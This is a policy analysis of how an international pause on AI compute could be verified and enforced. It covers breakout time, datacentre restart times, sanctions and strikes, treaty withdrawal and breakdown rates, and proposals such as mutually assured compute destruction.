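An inspector can discover that a country has restarted a datacentre but can't shut it down. Other governments have to respond, and their response has to take effect before the violator gets what it wanted. The value of verification therefore depends on what those governments can do in the time that detection gives them.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a party needs, after leaving or breaking the agreement, to gain a decisive capability. It has to get its chips running, train a model, and turn that model into an advantage that others can't undo. The others have less time than that:

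time to act = breakout time − time to detect − time to decide

Suppose a government openly restarts a million H100s for a three-month training run. If the restart takes two weeks, the run ends after about 15 weeks. Broken seals reveal the restart immediately, so if other governments take three weeks to decide on a response, they have about 12 weeks left to carry it out. Now suppose the same run takes place on hidden chips that need no restart, and an informant reveals it in the tenth week. Three weeks of deliberation would use up the remaining time.

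Nobody knows how long a government would need to turn a new model into a decisive advantage. Negotiators have more control over how long a site would take to restart, because they can choose how much of it to leave in place. The steps needed to restart a site with 100,000 H100s give a rough idea of how long that would take under each choice.

If the site is intact, engineers have to refit the missing conductor, refill the fuel tanks, test the cooling and replace whatever has failed. If inspectors have stripped out the network, engineers also have to install perhaps 300,000 high-speed cables. Two hundred technicians, each fitting and testing 100 cables a day, would take 15 days, plus time for the switches. Reinstalling chips from a warehouse can also be quick. When xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The whole project took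 122 days, in an existing factory building.

| State of the site | Rough time to restart |
|---|---|
| Switched off, intact | One to three weeks |
| Network removed, parts still in the country | One to two months |
| Chips removed, stored in the country | One to three months |
| Chips gone, chip factories running | A few months to a year |
| Building and chips destroyed, factories running | Four months at best, more likely one to two years |
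| Chips and factories destroyed | A decade or more |

The last row is Scher and colleagues' estimate, and the others follow from the steps above. They assume the government has spare parts and enough skilled workers, and that nobody interferes.

Shredding the chips from this site causes a much longer delay if the chip factories have also stopped. Factories making ten million H100-equivalents a year would replace those chips in under four days, so shredding them delays a country with access to new chips much less than it might appear to. If the factories have stopped, they must first restart, then a wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced production line, and the finished chips still need packaging.

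### From inspection to force

Most proposals first call for further investigation. Under the MIRI draft, a party with credible information about a suspected site can request a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

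Twenty-four hours is much better than the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, though 100,000 H100s could still finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The bigger weakness is that an inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Unless the accused party loses its vote, each of the two countries that matter most could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the United States and China run their own verification efforts and giving both of them all the information the treaty body collects.

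If the suspicion holds up, the draft calls for diplomacy and economic sanctions, then whatever other means countries have to disrupt or slow the work. Scher (2025) describes some of the steps in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in preparation. Other countries could increase their inspections, as the 2015 deal did in Iran, or freeze assets and ban travel, as the UN Security Council did to North Korea. Destroying AI infrastructure would be the last resort.

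The North Korean case suggests that sanctions are unlikely to stop a violation quickly. The Security Council imposed them after the first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea has since carried out five more. Sanctions may still deter a government that values trade more than it values AI. But they usually take years to have an effect, and a breakout from a power-down could be over in months.

Cutting off the supply of chips is also slow, because a country keeps the chips it already has. It works best against countries outside the agreement. Between the two leading powers, it favours the United States, which together with its allies controls most of the chipmaking machines and factories that China would want. China can do little to restrict American chip supply without moving against Taiwan, but it leads in making rare earths and the electrical transformers that anyone rebuilding datacentres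 would need.

Sabotage and force can act within the time available. Scher cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in the summer of 2025. Writing that August, Scher didn't yet know how well the strikes had worked. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and force Iran to negotiate the programme away have not so far succeeded.

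A large datacentre is an easier target than a centrifuge hall under a mountain, since it needs a lot of power and cooling. But bombing it doesn't destroy the model weights if someone has already copied them elsewhere. And the countries most likely to be struck under this agreement have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not. Perry World House describes how fast the fighting between India and Pakistan escalated in May 2025, when India struck deep inside Pakistan within days. An attack on datacentres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could escalate as quickly.

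A military strike could also hit an innocent country. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is cheating on a large scale, and the verifier detects 80% of real violations but has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Only about a quarter of alarms would be real (0.016 ÷ 0.065), which is a strong reason to inspect before doing anything irreversible. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also found a violation, the probability that it was real would rise to about 84%, still leaving roughly a one-in-six chance of bombing a country that had complied.

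Careful responses take time, so a short breakout time pushes governments towards the responses that do the most damage if they are wrong. Removing networking equipment or power transformers, so that a restart takes a few months longer, may help the agreement more than adding another layer of sensors.

### Leaving openly

Instead of cheating, a government can announce that it is leaving the agreement, and inspections cannot prevent that, as the inspectors at Yongbyon found. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They also foresee leaders fearing a covert project elsewhere and weighing that danger against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

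Arms control treaties normally allow withdrawal. The United States gave the required six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty in 2019. A notice period would help a compute pause only if the departing party kept its chips off until the period ended. If the chips could be restarted in two weeks, the other parties would be relying on a promise from a government that had just said it wanted to leave. They could reasonably ask for parts that are slow to replace to be stored abroad, which would make an early restart harder.

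Keeping the chips intact but switched off is stabilising in one respect. Everyone can restart, so the temptation to leave for a head start is fairly small. If the United States turned its datacentres back on and China followed a week later, the United States would have gained a week by leaving first, on top of the advantage of its larger stock. If all the chips were gone, the head start would go to whoever could rebuild fastest or had hidden the most. But if other countries respond by quickly restarting, the pause still ends in the race it was meant to prevent.

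Agreements can also lapse without any party withdrawing. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House attributes this partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and partly to American worries about whether the US arsenal was big enough, given China's nuclear build-up. China was never a party to the treaty. A pause between the United States and China could come under similar strain if a third country approached the frontier of AI development.

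### The estimate of breakdown

The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that its own proposed deal will break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Friedman gives the figure as 48%, and adds that individual authors see only a 3 to 15% chance of Plan A happening at all. The breakdown figure is one author's estimate, from *Deal Decline*, a supplement to *AI 2040*. It is a judgement about an agreement nobody has signed, so the second digit isn't meaningful.

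History gives it some support. Astral Codex Ten points to START, New START and the Iran deal, and adding a few well-known cases gives a slightly larger set:

| Agreement | Roughly how long it worked |
|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 30 years |
| INF Treaty | 31 years |
| START | 15 years |
| New START | 12 years, until Russia suspended participation |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 8 years |
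| Iran nuclear deal | 2 years |

Two of the six agreements failed within ten years. That is fewer than half, but the list is short and leaves out treaties that degraded without collapsing, which the 48% includes. Three of the four longest-lived agreements covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. A party to a compute pause might think that leaving would give it a decisive advantage, so the two failures deserve more weight than they get in a simple count.

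If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 48% chance of breakdown over ten years would mean about 6% a year, rising to a cumulative 73% over 20 years and 96% over 50. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which may need to stay in force for decades. The yearly risk may fall as governments get used to an arrangement, but it could also rise as better algorithms make cheating easier. One commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario is more hopeful about long pauses, and suggests that by 2126 the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now.

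### Chips that build up during a pause

The consequences of a breakdown depend on what the parties did while the deal was in force. Plan A lets monitored compute grow, so if the deal failed, the parties would race with far more hardware than they had when they signed it. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to holding a fire outside the city gates while filling the city with dry wood.

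The worry is that the extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so

- by 2033 the speed-up is 5², or 25 times
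- by 2040 it is 5⁴, or about 600 times.

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 14-hour figure is hard to believe, because it comes from extending a rule of thumb over four orders of magnitude, and some research steps take time however many chips there are. But even two weeks is less time than most governments need to agree on sanctions.

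Algorithms accumulate too. Companies under Plan A publish their research, and governments then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. A party that left the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

Forethought argues that this makes the pause less stable, because a government that expects a rival to get superintelligence within a week of defecting has a reason to defect first. How much the danger matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, a failed Plan A could leave the world much worse off than no plan.

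### Datacentres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project proposes to address this problem by making the new chips easy to destroy. Under what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would build its post-deal datacentres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the American datacentres.

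The datacentres' locations are meant to make fighting unnecessary. The United States couldn't defend datacentres in Mongolia against China, but it could rig them so that nobody could capture them in working order. A Plan A co-author argues that if the sites were further from the rival, it would be more likely to start a war by attacking them, or to leave them intact because destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips at home, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, everyone would be roughly back where they began.

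Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with interests of their own. Mongolia would also need a new power system. Twenty million H100s draw about 28 gigawatts, many times what all of Mongolia's power stations can produce, and Plan A's stock would be much larger than 20 million H100s.

A deeper objection is that the threat may not be believable. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Forethought points out that the same logic here would stop a country from destroying its rival's datacentres, because the rival would retaliate in kind. If the United States defected, China could race with all its chips intact, or carry out the threat and lose nearly all of them along with America's. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's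 compute and China 20%, but the split in the home reserves is 80% to 8%. Carrying out the threat would therefore also worsen China's relative position, from about half of America's compute to a tenth. The Americans might also have already copied their new model to safety.

Destroying only datacentres wouldn't be enough, because a defector with working chip factories and many robots would soon rebuild. Plan A therefore lets the rival destroy the factories and robots too. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. It is hard to imagine a president ordering the loss of most of the American economy because a panel of experts suspected a forbidden training run in China.

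*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* develops that last point. Radar can detect incoming missiles, and each nuclear power knows that the others can detect them. Specialists would argue about the evidence that an intelligence explosion had started. A government might therefore expect its rival to use the lever for reasons other than an intelligence explosion. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, Beijing could gain by damaging both economies. A leader might also trigger the destruction in anger.

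According to the same critique, Plan A has almost no intermediate steps between a disagreement and ruin. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they reach a deal. Countries would want to know how such disputes would be settled before giving each other so much power over their economies. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even the loosely structured version was better than today's race.

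That is a fair reply to someone who prefers the status quo, but it doesn't make the threat more credible. A good procedure is also hard to find. The critique offers the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a model, but that system stopped hearing appeals in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Friedman expects exposed datacentres to invite pre-emption, seizure and destruction in a false alarm. The owner of a datacentre in Mongolia would be under pressure to use it before losing it, whereas the owner of nuclear missiles on submarines can wait because the missiles can survive a first strike. To prevent hesitation, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb datacentres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but with error rates anything like those in the earlier example it would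 be a terrible idea, because every false alarm that got past the software would destroy a large part of the world economy.

### Keeping the stock small

The alternative is to avoid building up the chips. Forethought leans towards banning new datacentres and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Its main reason is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but undoing a build-up would mean destroying assets worth trillions of dollars.

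There are good arguments on the other side. With plenty of compute, developers can use less efficient models that reason in readable text and are probably easier to supervise. Software also leaks to hidden projects much more easily than hardware does. A hidden stock of compute matters more when the legal stock is small. The table compares the options, assuming an initial stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and a covert project with 100,000.

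| Arrangement | If the deal collapses | 100,000 hidden chips compared with the legal stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows a hundredfold | A race 25 times as fast, unless someone destroys the chips | 0.005% |
| Stock frozen, chips in use | A race at the original speed, starting at once | 0.5% |
| Stock frozen, chips off | A race at the original speed, starting within weeks | 0.5%, but nothing else is running |
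| Chips and factories dismantled | A long rebuilding period | The largest AI cluster in the world |

People who otherwise agree on a good deal disagree about the last row. In an online discussion, a commenter proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, chip factories, and chipmaking equipment. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry and retraining leading models would take 10 to 20 years, which the parties could use to revive the agreement. An author from the AI Futures Project thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project could keep improving its algorithms during long negotiations. The commenter replied that most hidden chips would break within about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that governments committed enough to destroy their own factories would bomb it.

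A power-down falls between these positions. It adds no chips for a later race and leaves the parties free to restart or dismantle the existing ones, but it gives only weeks of warning and costs about $10 billion a month in idle hardware. Removing networking equipment and electrical transformers would extend the warning to months. The parties would get years of warning only if they also shut the chip factories and kept them shut long enough for the people who know how to run them to find other work.
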